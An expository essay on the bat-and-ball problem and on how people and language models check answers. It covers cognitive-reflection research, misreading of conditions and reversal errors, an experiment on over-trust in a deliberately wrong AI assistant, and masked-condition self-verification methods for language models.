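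According to Meyer, a mistake often corrupts the later reasoning that would have exposed it. He and Frederick compare this with several older findings. In Wason's four-card task, where people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, participants tend to rationalize a bad choice instead of changing it. In the *Einstellung* effect, having just used one method keeps people from noticing an important feature of the current problem. Meyer and Frederick also point out that nobody really believes $100 and $10 are $100 apart, so the respondents seem to hold two contradictory beliefs.

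Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The people who solved the problem had just read that the bat costs $100 more than the ball, so when asked about the difference, they could repeat this fact without subtracting. The people who received the prices had, by Meyer's description, nothing to repeat, so they had to subtract. If this is what happened, the three quarters were doing the empty check, confirming a condition by using the condition itself. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. In either case, writing down $100 − $10 = $90 before looking back at the stated difference should help.

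A person can also do the arithmetic correctly but accept a wrong answer because they stop checking too soon. Cognitive scientist Nick Byrd, who reviews the paper in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, says one of the experiments suggests that most people get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. Adding 10 cents to $1.00 reverses that subtraction, so it gives $1.10 unless the solver makes an arithmetic mistake. This partial check would feel like a success, but it leaves out the condition that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, which an answer of 10 cents doesn't meet.

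### Answers that are nearly right

The answer of 10 cents also nearly meets that condition, since a difference of 90 cents is close to $1.00. Meyer and Frederick propose that people are "approximate checkers" who, even when thinking deliberately, accept a roughly correct intuitive answer without fully checking it.

As researchers reduced the price difference between the bat and the ball, people slowed down, and the share who solved the problem rose from 14 to 57 percent.

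The table below illustrates the reason with figures that are not from the experiment. It keeps the total at $1.10 and varies the required difference.

| Required difference | Lure for the ball | Bat, if the lure is right | Actual difference | Correct price of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 10 cents | $1.00 | 90 cents | 5 cents |
| 80 cents | 30 cents | 80 cents | 50 cents | 15 cents |
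| 60 cents | 50 cents | 60 cents | 10 cents | 25 cents |
| 40 cents | 70 cents | 40 cents | the ball costs 30 cents more | 35 cents |

If the required difference is *D* cents, the lure is 110 − *D*, and it misses the required difference by the same amount. A smaller required difference therefore means a larger miss. In the last row, the lure makes the bat cheaper than the ball, which contradicts the problem in a way anyone can see without subtracting. A full substitution check would reject the lure in all four rows because it allows no margin. A rough check would accept it in the first row and probably reject it in the last.

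This is also a second possible explanation for why people do better on Frederick's banana and bagel problem. Subtracting 13 from 37 gives 24 cents for the bagel, which leaves 13 cents for the banana. But the banana is supposed to cost more than the bagel, so the wrong answer is much easier to reject once someone has it.

People slowed down, which supports Meyer and Frederick's account. If a smaller difference had merely made the problem easier, they should have answered faster. But changing the difference also makes the lure a less natural split of the total and, at some point, an odd price for a ball. Meyer says the only way the researchers could stop people from giving the intuitive answer was to change the question so that the easy calculation no longer produced a plausible one. Being plausible is not quite the same as being approximately correct, and the experiment varies both.

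The rough standard also appears to conflict with the responses of people who were given the prices of $100 and $10, because they did not accept a difference of $90 as close enough to $100. Presumably people apply the rough standard when deciding whether to check an answer, not when doing the arithmetic after somebody asks for it. When an answer looks about right, they never do the exact subtraction.

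### What people sense without checking

People who answer 10 cents often have some sense that something is wrong, according to a separate line of research, much of it by the psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues.

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) compared people's confidence in their answers to a standard problem and to a control version, which gave the price of one item outright so that subtracting it from the total was the correct method. People who got the standard problem wrong were less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control. If they had swapped the standard problem for an easier one without noticing, as the theory of attribute substitution holds, they should have been equally confident in both answers.

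*Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014) used a questionnaire to measure people's sense that their answers were wrong. People who gave a wrong answer to the standard problem reported a significant feeling of error, and this feeling was a sign of an actual mistake.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean that people have detected the error, though. In *Exploring the determinants of confidence in the bat-and-ball problem*, Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017) found that confidence depended on how people had verified their answer and on how difficult the problem seemed. People may be less confident partly because they know they haven't checked, or because the problem contains a sentence that is harder to read than the one in the control. Their doubt also can't be very strong, since the people in Frederick's study who answered 10 cents expected nearly everyone to solve the problem.

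In three studies reported in *Second-guess* (2019), Bago, Raoelison and De Neys let people guess again after they had answered the bat-and-ball problem. People who had given the intuitive answer, 10 cents, mostly guessed lower the second time. Blind guesses would mostly have been higher, because there is far more room above 10 cents than below it. The researchers conclude that these people don't know the correct answer but do grasp that it must be smaller. However, an invitation to guess again hints that the first guess was wrong, so people may have worked out the direction only at that point, without having felt any doubt when they first answered.

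If people do have such doubts, the doubts can help them decide which answers to check, since doubt takes no deliberate effort and nobody checks every number that comes to mind. Doubt might even make someone reread the question and notice a misread condition. A check can miss that mistake, because the solver may substitute the answer into the wrong problem and see it pass. But a feeling that the ball should be cheaper does not distinguish 5 cents from 7, or show that 10 is wrong to someone inclined to defend it. The hint experiments are consistent with this, since many people in them didn't find the answer even though they knew for certain that 10 was wrong.

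### What people say while solving the problem

Confidence ratings are collected after people answer, but Szaszi and colleagues (2017) asked people to think aloud while they worked on the CRT. Among those who ended up with a wrong answer, 39 percent had reflected on their first response, so a failure to look again doesn't explain their errors. The other 61 percent showed no sign of reflecting, which suggests that Kahneman and Frederick were at least partly right that people monitor their intuitive answers only lightly.

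In the same study, 77 percent of correct final answers unexpectedly came from people who had started with the correct answer or a line of thought that led to it, rather than first saying the lure and then rejecting it. Byrd reports that in his team's recordings, the share of correct answers that people reached without apparent reflection ranged from about 20 to 80 percent, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball problem.

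These findings are hard to reconcile with the crossed-out tens in Frederick's margins, and the dispute continues. Meyer and Frederick accept that some people answer correctly without reflecting, but they doubt that most correct answers arise that way. Meyer objects that in an earlier study that reported this, people answered several modified versions of the problem, and many of the "intuitive" solutions came in later trials. By then, people may have been quickly applying a method they had already worked out. Recordings can also miss a thought that passes before anyone says it. Around half of participants in such studies may have seen the problem before, so some of the quick correct answers could be memories.

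A correct answer is poor evidence that someone checked. Some solvers test the intuitive answer of 10 cents and reject it, but others set the problem up properly from the start and never have a wrong answer to catch.

### Feedback and training

Experiments suggest that when a student answers 10 cents, showing them why it is wrong works much better than just marking it wrong.

Repetition alone does little to correct the error. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and de Neys (2019) repeatedly gave people versions of the problem and recorded both their first hunch and their answer after thinking. Both remained mostly wrong throughout. The few people who learned to correct the error then had correct first hunches on later problems.

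Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, tested the effect of feedback. In two studies, participants solved 15 standard and 15 control problems in three blocks, and half of them were told during the middle block whether each answer was right. On average, feedback had no significant effect beyond that of repetition, but a few participants did improve consistently. An exploratory analysis found that these participants had slowed down more on the standard problems than on the controls before they received any feedback, and that they spent longer thinking after being told they were wrong. Feedback seems to help people who already have some doubt, although the group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

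Explanations have a much larger effect. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, first tried their training on 104 people who did not already know the answer. After solving the original problem, everyone read a short text explaining that the answer was 5 cents and that many people think it is 10. The text then showed by substitution that 10 cents fails and 5 cents works.

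The next problem had the same structure. A banana and an apple cost $1.40, and the banana costs $1.00 more than the apple. The intuitive but wrong answer for the apple's price is 40 cents, and the correct answer is 20 cents. The share of people who answered correctly rose from 21.2 percent on the bat-and-ball problem, before the explanation, to 68.3 percent on this one, after it.

After a second explanation, participants got a third problem, about 150 pens and pencils, with at most 6.5 seconds to read and answer it. Of the 89 people who answered in time, 53.9 percent were right, compared with 24.7 percent of the same people on the original problem. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the training, because the original problem had a blank to fill in, while the third offered four choices, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

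In the main studies, Boissin and colleagues compared trained participants with a control group that received no explanation. Participants first answered under time pressure while holding something in memory, which left little capacity for deliberate thought. They then answered again without either constraint. After training, most participants got the first answer right and had nothing to correct. The improvement was still there when the researchers retested participants two months later.

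It is less clear what the participants learned. The researchers deliberately left out the shortcut of halving the number that comes to mind, but a reader who sees 10 replaced by 5 can easily spot it, and people can halve 40 or 50 within a few seconds. Someone who has learned this trick can solve every problem of this type without checking, but it wouldn't help them with the lily pad problem. Someone who has learned to put the answer back into the problem might do better there as well. The training clearly teaches people to solve bat-and-ball problems, but we can't tell from their performance on problems with the same structure whether it also teaches them to check.

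Feedback and hints indicate that an answer is wrong, while the training text worked through the calculation that shows it is wrong. Most people who read the calculation could use it, so the label "hopeless" seems wrong if it means that nothing would help.

### Checking an answer from an AI assistant

The people who were given prices of $100 and $10 judged the difference correctly, which suggests that errors are easier to see in numbers one didn't come up with oneself. But Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that people often don't check an AI assistant's answers well, even though they didn't come up with those answers either.

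The assistant was a version of ChatGPT built into the survey, and participants could consult it or ignore it. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some problems, chosen at random, and to confidently give the intuitive wrong answer on the others, each time with a short rationale. Because about half of its answers were wrong by design, the experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often an assistant produces one.

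In the first study, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, 121 of them without an assistant. The others had an assistant and consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they accepted 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gives the correct answer | 71.0% |
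| Assistant gives the lure | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the assistant's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. The 79.8 percent figure overstates how many people the assistant misled, because it gave the intuitive wrong answer, which many would have reached alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure, although it includes problems on which the participant never opened the chat. If all the harm came from the 52.8 percent of problems where people did consult it, the wrong answer lowered accuracy on those problems by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

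Having the assistant also raised people's average confidence to 77.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly if they happened to get more wrong answers. Doubt is one of the few things that might prompt people to check an answer, but Shaw observes in an article from the researchers' university that AI speaks with confidence and "carries few markers of doubt" (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The paper argues that such fluent answers weaken the signals that would normally make people stop and think.

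The habit can change. In the study with money and feedback, people who got both rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, while people who got neither rejected 20.0 percent. Even with both, people failed to reject more than half.

Shaw and Nave pooled all the studies and examined the cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People followed it in 73.2 percent of these cases, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7 percent, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly in 7.1 percent. So when people rejected the wrong answer unprompted, they found the right one about three times out of four. This result is much closer than anything in the hint experiments to Frederick's claim that catching the error amounts to solving the problem. However, people who notice an error without a hint are probably better at such problems to begin with, and some will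 have solved the problem before seeing that the assistant disagreed.

It is still unclear why people did so well with the prices they were given and so badly with the assistant's answers. The most obvious difference is the question they had to answer. Meyer and Frederick asked whether two prices differed by $100, which requires little more than subtraction. Shaw and Nave asked participants to solve a problem, without telling them to test the assistant's number against each condition. The assistant also seemed authoritative, and its answer often matched what people already had in mind. If the question matters most, people who see the whole problem along with an assistant's prices of $1.00 and 10 cents should reject those prices when asked for the difference between them. If authority or agreement with their own first thought matters more, many would still say the difference is a dollar.

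## When the conditions themselves are misread

Suppose someone reads the bat-and-ball problem too quickly. They see that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, but they misread "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "the bat costs $1.00." They subtract and get 10 cents for the ball. When they substitute this answer back, the bat costs $1.00 and the total is $1.10, as they expect. The wrong answer passes because they checked it against the misread condition.

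This check would have ruled out a ball at 20 cents, but it tested the answer against the wrong problem. Substitution compares an answer with the conditions as the solver understood them, so an answer correctly calculated from them will always pass. The check can therefore catch a calculation error, but not a misreading that the solver repeats while checking.

Substituting an answer back exposes a misreading if the solver doesn't repeat it during the check. Someone who misreads the bat-and-ball problem and answers 10 cents, but reads it correctly while checking, will notice that the bat costs only 90 cents more than the ball, not $1.00 more. A solver may also correctly get 5 cents, then misread the problem during the check as saying that the bat costs $1.00, and reject the answer because the total is $1.05 instead of $1.10. After a failed check, it helps to reread the conditions before changing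 the answer.

### How likely a check is to catch a misreading

Let *r* be the probability that a solver who has misread a condition misreads it the same way when checking. If the misreading recurs, the wrong answer passes. If it doesn't, the solver tests the answer against the real condition and sees it fail, assuming the arithmetic is right. So

chance of catching the error = 1 − *r*.

A solver who checks from memory doesn't reread the text, so *r* is 1 and the chance of catching the error is zero, however carefully the solver does the sums.

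Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people answer 10 cents. Forty of them misread the condition about the difference, and the other 60 read it correctly but wrote down the first number that came to mind. All of them then reread the problem and run a full substitution check. If *r*, the share of misreaders who misread the condition again, is 0.75, then 30 of the 40 accept their answer and 10 catch the error. The 60 who read the condition correctly also catch the error, for a total of 70. In general, if a share *m* of the wrong answers comes from misreading, the check catches a share 1 − *mr* of all the wrong answers, here 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.7.

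Rereading several times may help less than expected. If the rereadings were independent, three of them would catch 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent, of the misreadings. But suppose 30 of the 40 people would misread the sentence every time, and the other 10 would never misread it again. Then *r* is still 0.75 on the first rereading, but the second and third catch no more misreadings.

### Whether people who answer 10 cents have misread the problem

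The theory of attribute substitution implies that *m* is large for the bat and ball, because it holds that people drop the words "more than the ball". Meyer, Frederick and Spunt tested this by asking people what the problem said, in an unpublished 2013 draft that *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* summarises. Of the people who had answered 5 cents, 94 percent recalled the problem correctly, compared with 61 percent of those who had answered 10 cents.

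The theory predicts this gap. Gros et al. (2024) also use memory errors in this way, with recall and sentence-recognition tasks that explore how far false memories reveal the way a solver pictured a problem. But people recall a problem after they have answered it, so the wrong answer may have shaped the memory. Someone who is sure of 10 cents may reconstruct a problem in which 10 cents is right, and someone who got 5 cents has probably spent longer on the phrase that matters. According to the blog essay, a third factor could also cause both the wrong answer and the bad memory, and inattention is an obvious candidate.

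The 61 percent figure seems more informative than the gap. People can hardly reproduce a phrase they never took in, so most of those who answered 10 cents had read the condition well enough to repeat it. Even if all the other 39 percent had misread it and would do so every time, so that *m* is 0.39 and *r* is 1, a full substitution check would still expose the error for 61 percent of those who made it. The true share of misreaders is probably lower than 39 percent, since people can forget a phrase they understood, and 6 percent of those who had just solved the problem couldn't recall it correctly either.

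Hoover and Healy (2019), in *The Bat-and-Ball Problem*, argue that the error is a conscious process. They contrast this with the traditional account, in which people blindly neglect the critical information and so solve an easier problem. If they are right, someone can be aware that the bat must cost $1 more than the ball and still answer 10 cents.

A memory test can't show whether someone used the phrase in the calculation. They may recite "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" and still have worked out the ball's price as if the bat cost $1.00.

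The 2013 draft also reports tests of ways to make the phrase "more than the ball" harder to miss. With the phrase in bold, 29 percent of people solved the problem, compared with 24 percent for the plain version. Printing the real problem together with the easier one that people supposedly answer raised the share to 35 percent. If people had merely skimmed past the words, these changes should have helped much more.

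### Where people look

Eye movements provide stronger evidence for misreading because researchers can record them while people are still solving the problem. In *Response*, Mata and Ferreira (2018) defend two such experiments they ran with colleagues. In the first, students at the University of Heidelberg saw a version that gave the total price as 110 euros and a control version that gave the ball's price as 10 euros and asked for the bat's. Both versions included the same sentence stating that the bat costs 100 euros more than the ball, but it made the obvious answer wrong only when the total was given.

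The researchers had usable recordings from 44 students. Those who solved the standard version went back to the critical sentence more than twice as often as those who didn't. They also looked at it for longer in the standard version than in the control, while the others, on average, did not. The second experiment, with 58 students and three problems of each type, gave a similar result. If anything, the successful students spent less time on the opening sentence, which only introduced the items, so they were not simply more attentive.

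The extra looks at the critical sentence may be a result of good reasoning rather than its cause, since a student who has begun to suspect the obvious answer, or who is setting up an equation, has a reason to go back to it. Looking back also doesn't guarantee understanding. In the first experiment, only 38.6 percent of those who returned to the sentence solved the problem.

Mata and Ferreira also showed people a reasoning problem again after they had answered it, sometimes with a small change that made the intuitive answer correct. People who had answered wrongly were worse at noticing the change. When the researchers kept the length of the text from revealing the change, only 10.7 percent of them noticed it. Like the recall data, this result partly measures memory, since a reader may understand a sentence without remembering its exact wording. It is therefore weaker evidence than it appears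 that these people had not taken in the critical words.

Confidence ratings are also consistent with misreading, since someone who has correctly solved the wrong problem has no reason to doubt the answer. Mata and Ferreira cite studies in which people who answered wrongly were 85 or 91.5 percent confident on average. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found that people are about as confident in their wrong CRT answers as in their correct answers to general-knowledge questions. But they are even more confident in their correct CRT answers, so those who err may have some doubt. High confidence could also come from not checking the answer.

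Two other findings suggest that misreading is not the whole explanation. In *Second-guess*, people who had answered 10 cents understood that the right answer must be smaller, but 10 cents is the right answer to the misread problem. And many people keep their answer even when shown simple arithmetic that contradicts it, according to the abstract reproduced in *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams*. Someone who had only skipped a phrase would presumably accept the correction.

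Researchers on both sides allow for differences between people. In the first eye-tracking experiment, 33 to 44 percent of those who erred, depending on the measure, paid more attention to the critical sentence in the standard version than in the control. In the second, 52 to 56 percent did. Misreading probably explains a substantial minority of the wrong answers. Many of the rest seem to come from people who read the condition but left it out of their calculation.

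### Getting the words right and the equation wrong

*Precise/not precise (PNP)*, an article about using the pattern of errors to tell intuitive from analytic thinking, gives a reason to think the calculation is at fault. Intuitive estimates vary, but most people give exactly the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 10 cents. The article therefore attributes this answer to a wrong procedure that the numbers strongly suggest and that people carry out exactly.

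*Adieu Bias*, a study of training for French speakers, gives the example of a park with 140 adults and children in total, and 100 more adults than children. If *x* is the number of children, the correct equation is 100 + 2*x* = 140, which gives 20 children. The study suggests that people use 100 + *x* = 140 instead, which gives 40.

Substituting 40 into 100 + *x* = 140 confirms the answer, but substituting it into the original problem shows that it is wrong, because 40 children would mean 140 adults and 180 people in total. A check that goes back only as far as the equation misses this error, even if the solver read the problem correctly.

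The best-known example of this type of mistake comes from research on algebra teaching. *The underlying neural bases of the reversal error while solving algebraic word problems* (Ventura-Campos, Ferrando-Esteve and Epifanio, 2022) describes a study by John Clement in which first-year engineering students had to write an equation for the sentence "There are six times as many students as professors at this university", using *S* for the number of students and *P* for the number of professors. The correct equation is *S* = 6*P*, but the most common wrong answer was *P* = 6*S*.

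Substituting numbers quickly reveals the mistake. A university with six students and one professor fits the sentence, so *S* is 6 and *P* is 1. Then *P* = 6*S* becomes 1 = 36, which is false, while *S* = 6*P* becomes 6 = 6.

Substitution catches the reversed equation only if the solver checks the answer against the problem's wording. Suppose the problem goes on to ask how many students there are if there are 12 professors. A solver with the reversed equation gets 2 students, and putting 2 back into that equation gives 12 = 6 × 2, so the answer seems correct. Checking it against the sentence reveals the error, because a university with 12 professors and 2 students doesn't have six times as many students as professors. Common sense would probably reject that answer anyway, but if the sentence compared two unfamiliar chemicals, the solver would have to rely on the substitution.

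Researchers have proposed two explanations for the reversal, and they have different consequences for checking:

- *Word-order matching.* The student translates from left to right without picturing anything, so "six times as many students as professors" becomes 6*S* = *P*.
- *Static comparison.* The student correctly pictures one professor with six students, then writes *P* = 6*S* as shorthand for the picture. The letters work as labels, much as in "1 foot = 12 inches", instead of standing for numbers.

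Students who only matched the word order may well catch the error if they imagine the situation. That won't help students who used the letters as labels, because they already picture the situation correctly and believe the equation describes it. Rereading the sentence would only reassure them, so they need to replace each letter with a number and do the multiplication.

The word-order explanation has somewhat better support. Basque-Spanish bilinguals made significantly fewer reversals in Basque, where translating the sentence word by word can't produce the reversed equation. Using different letters, or writing out "number of students" in full, made no difference, although it should have helped students who treat letters as labels. But inserting a multiplication sign between the 6 and the *S* did reduce the errors. Ventura-Campos and colleagues conclude that different people may make the mistake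 for different reasons.

Their own experiment offers weak evidence that checking matters. Five of their 20 participants reversed equations in a brain scanner, where time was limited, but not on similar problems outside it. The researchers suggest that these participants had no opportunity in the scanner to test an equation after writing it. They cite earlier work by Wollman and by Pawley and colleagues (2005) for the view that competent solvers usually test their equations and sometimes correct a reversal as a result. Five people are too few to prove much, and the discomfort of the scanner may also have contributed to the errors.

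### Arithmetic that the question does not need

People sometimes misread a problem by seeing a calculation where none is needed. In *When and why people perform mindless math*, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2022) asked people how many cubic feet of dirt are in an empty box that measures three feet each way. 54 percent answered 27, and only 26 percent gave the correct answer, zero.

The paper's three main studies had 3,193 participants. In the first, 1,794 people each answered one of three questions, with either easy or slightly harder numbers. One question asks how many pens Billy has left if he has 28 pens and gives away 9 pencils. He still has 28, but many people answer 19. Another asks how many boxes a man needs to pack 288 rolls of toilet paper if a box holds 12 rolls and a crate holds 6 boxes. Dividing 288 by 12 gives the correct answer, 24, but many people divide again by 6 and answer 4,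 which is the number of crates.

| Question | Numbers | Correct | Did the needless calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 4 pens, 2 pencils | 90% | 10% |
| Pens | 28 pens, 9 pencils | 72% | 27% |
| Toilet paper | 10 rolls, 5 to a box, 2 boxes to a crate | 92% | 7% |
| Toilet paper | 288 rolls, 12 to a box, 6 boxes to a crate | 72% | 24% |

The third question, about a man who buys one of three priced snacks, led to even more needless calculations. Across all three questions, 91 percent of the wrong answers came from the needless calculation, so the people who gave those answers were not guessing or miscounting.

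When someone has misread the conditions, checking the arithmetic seems to confirm the wrong answer. Someone who answered 19 can add the 9 back and get 28. Someone who answered 4 can multiply 4 by 6 and then by 12 and get 288. Lawson and colleagues point out that this check makes people more certain of the wrong answer, because it shows them they calculated correctly.

A substitution check works better when the solver goes back to the words of the problem. If Billy has 19 pens left, he must have given away 9 pens, but in the text he gives away only pencils. If the man needs 4 boxes, they must hold 288 rolls, but 4 boxes of 12 hold only 48. The last step of the check, confirming that the number is the quantity in the question, would also catch the toilet-paper error.

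Surprisingly, people did more needless arithmetic when it was harder. Laziness can't be the reason, since subtracting 9 from 28 takes more effort than writing down 28. In a third study, with 797 people and eight versions of the snack question, accuracy fell from 66 percent with the easiest prices to 41 percent with the hardest, but only from 98 to 88 percent when the task really was to add all three prices. Lawson and colleagues suggest that a slightly demanding sum draws attention away from the question, and that people may also feel that doing it looks more impressive. The trend eventually reverses. With one set of very awkward prices, 63 percent of people answered correctly, compared with 46 percent for moderately awkward ones, perhaps because an unpleasant enough sum makes people look at the question again.

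The second study asked people how they had reached their answers. Of those who answered correctly, nearly nine in ten said they had done no addition, and about one in ten said they had added the prices and then discarded the sum. Self-reports are not fully reliable, and people may not have counted a sum they discarded. If the reports are accurate, most correct answers came from reading the question properly from the start.

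### Getting a second reading

The formula suggests that a solver can improve a check by reading the problem differently the second time, to try to lower *r*, or by asking somebody who is less likely to repeat the mistake.

The simplest remedy is to reread the problem before checking. In the second study by Lawson and colleagues, people who read the opening sentence more times were more likely to answer correctly. But the benefit was smaller when the numbers were harder, and the people who chose to reread may already have been more careful. In the 2013 draft, the share of correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem rose only from 45 to 50 percent with warnings, even though one warning told people that many readers go too fast and answer a different question.

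Rereading the problem is still worthwhile because it takes little time and checking from memory cannot catch a misreading. It probably works best when the solver does the arithmetic directly from the text, one sentence at a time. For example, someone checking prices of $1.00 and 10 cents against "the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball" has to subtract one price from the other, which makes the words "more than" harder to skip.

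Restating each condition is more demanding. A solver can copy a sentence word for word without understanding it, and the recall data suggest that many people could copy it perfectly and still answer 10 cents. Putting the condition into one's own words tests understanding, but a solver who has misunderstood it will write down the misunderstanding. It might be better to ask a question that includes the candidate answer, such as "Is $1.00 a dollar more than 10 cents?" Even this can fail, since many people insisted that their own prices of $100 and $10 were $100 apart.

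Lawson and colleagues propose something similar for an earlier stage, in which people list the elements of a problem and draw a diagram of how they relate before calculating. They think that merely telling people to deliberate may lead them to do the needless arithmetic more diligently. The proposal is plausible, but they did not test it. For the pens question, the list would contain pens, pencils and a gift of pencils, and anyone who wrote it out would probably see that the gift includes no pens.

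The third remedy is to have someone else write down the conditions, ideally without seeing the first solver's answer or working. In the formula, *r* is then the chance that the second person makes the same mistake. This should be lower than the chance that the first solver repeats it, because the first solver has already misread the problem once and now has an answer to defend.

The second reader doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. In the plain version in the 2013 draft, 24 percent of people solved the bat and ball problem. If everyone else answered 10 cents, and the recall rates of 94 and 61 percent apply to these two groups, about 69 percent of people could state the problem correctly from memory. This rough estimate is nearly three times the share who solved it, and people should do better with the text in front of them. Asking a second person for the conditions is therefore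 much safer than asking for the answer, which would most likely be 10 cents again.

A second reader helps less when the wording is ambiguous, because both readers can misread it in the same way. If both take "$1.00 more" to mean "at least $1.00 more," they will agree on the conditions and accept 4 cents as the price of the ball. If they write down different conditions, they at least know to reread the text.

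## How language models check an answer by recovering a given number

A language model working alone has to test its answer against the same text it may have misread, and many word problems contain nothing to test the answer against. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example. Jim watches television for 2 hours and then reads for half as long, 3 times a week. How many hours does he spend on this over 4 weeks?

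Each session takes 2 + 1 = 3 hours, so a week takes 9 hours and four weeks take 36. Putting 36 back into the problem doesn't test the answer, because the calculation used all the given numbers and the text contains no other fact about the total. The only direct test is to redo the calculation, and a solver who made a mistake the first time may well repeat it.

In the *masked-condition check*, the solver creates the missing test by hiding one given number, assuming the candidate answer is true, solving for the hidden number and comparing the result with the original. Suppose the solver hides the number of sessions a week in Jim's problem, which is 3. One session a week would take 12 hours over four weeks, so a total of 36 hours means 36 ÷ 12 = 3 sessions a week, which matches. A solver who forgot to count Jim's reading time would have answered 24. The check then gives 24 ÷ 12 = 2 sessions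 a week instead of 3, so 24 is wrong.

If changing the hidden number always changes the answer, only the correct answer can lead back to the original number. Recovering that number is then exactly as conclusive as a flawless recalculation. In practice, the same slip is less likely to happen twice, because the check uses division where the solver multiplied. Pólya used the same reversal to invent exercises.

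The bat-and-ball problem already has a spare condition to test an answer against, so the masked-condition check uses the same arithmetic as an ordinary substitution check. The intuitive answer of 10 cents fails both versions of the masked check. With the total hidden, it gives $1.20 instead of $1.10, and with the difference hidden, it gives 90 cents instead of $1.00.

Even here, hiding the number is useful because it rules out the empty check, in which the solver would reuse that number. But a language model whose training data included the bat-and-ball problem many times might still fill in $1.10 from memory.

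### Voting as the baseline

A language model picks each next word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. The simplest way to use this is to sample several answers and take the most common one, a method called self-consistency. Because it involves no checking, it is the natural baseline for methods that use extra computation to check answers.

As with people, voting picks the wrong answer when a lure is the most common one. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The answer is 21, since 21 + 23 + 25 = 69, but dividing 69 by 3 gives 23, the middle number. When the researchers sampled 40 answers, 23 came up 24 times and 21 came up 16 times.

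Still, the correct answer usually wins the vote. In *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested models on GSM8K, a widely used set of multi-step grade-school math problems. The stronger model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, solved 60.8 percent of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning once and 78.0 percent with voting. A check is worth the extra computation only if it raises accuracy above 78.0 percent.

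### Scoring each answer by what it recovers

Weng and colleagues proposed the masked-condition check as a form of *self-verification*, in which a language model checks its own answer without outside help. It works as follows:

1. The model solves the problem five times, which produces up to five different candidate answers.
2. It rewrites the question and each candidate as a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam", and adds this to the problem as a new condition.
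3. A simple text search finds the numbers in the problem and replaces each in turn with X.
4. The model solves for X ten times, again writing out its reasoning.
5. The candidate that returns the hidden numbers most often becomes the final answer.

The repetition in step 4 matters because a single attempt often leaves candidates tied. In the apple problem, the candidates were 18 and 2, and the hidden number was 10. The model recovered the 10 once using 18 and four times using 2, so the method chose 2.

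The researchers also tried a simpler true-or-false check, which asked the model whether the conditions and the candidate answer were all correct. This check generally did worse on arithmetic. They suggest that having to find a specific number makes the model more likely to use the information it has.

On GSM8K, the check raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 60.8 to 65.1 percent. The average gain over eight datasets, six of them arithmetic, was 2.3 percentage points. An older model, code-davinci-001, improved only from 13.8 to 13.9 percent on GSM8K, presumably because a model that can rarely solve a problem can also rarely recover a given number from the answer.

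These comparisons are with a single attempt. When Weng and colleagues used the check to choose between the two answers with the most votes, it raised accuracy on GSM8K only from 78.0 to 78.3 percent, and the average gain over voting on the eight datasets was 0.2 points. That is a very small gain for the extra work, which comes to roughly 114 outputs for one problem. A GSM8K problem contains 3.8 numbers on average, and problems with disputed answers had 2.8 different candidate answers. The total counts ten attempts at each hidden number for each candidate, plus the original solutions and the rewriting.

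Another analysis measures the check more directly. It covers only the 601 of 1,306 GSM8K problems where the samples included both the correct answer and at least one wrong one. The check chose the correct answer 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.7 percent for choosing a candidate at random. On MultiArith, an easier set of problems, it was right 89.0 percent of the time. Recovering numbers therefore helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, but on the harder problems the check still chose wrongly in about two cases out of five.

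### Combining recovery with the vote

Choosing an answer only by what it recovers throws away the information in the votes. Jiang and colleagues keep both. They give each candidate a vote share, which is its fraction of the sampled answers, and a recovery share, which is its fraction of all the successful recoveries. The final score is

score = √(vote share × recovery share).

For the problem about three odd numbers, the researchers hid the 69. Starting from 21, the model returned 69 in all ten attempts. Starting from 23, it returned 23 + 25 + 27 = 75 every time. The recovery shares are therefore 1 and 0, and the scores are √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63 for 21 and practically zero for 23, so the check selects 21 over the majority answer, 23. An appendix gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 for the same problem, but 21 still scores higher.

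The vote can also correct for a mistake in the check. In one problem, Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the correct answer is 1.90 dollars. Some samples gave 190, the right amount in cents. Hiding the 4 doesn't reveal the wrong unit, because 190 cents minus 15 dimes still leaves 4 dimes. The recovery share favoured 190 by 0.57 to 0.43, but the vote favoured 1.90 by 0.7 to 0.3, which was enough for 1.90 to be selected.

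Jiang and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on six arithmetic datasets. They sampled 40 solutions from text-davinci-003 and 10 from each of the other two, then made eight attempts to recover each number. The table gives average accuracy in percent, using the better of their two prompts:

| Model | One attempt | Vote | Weng and colleagues' method | Recovery alone | Vote and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
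| text-davinci-003 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.6 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
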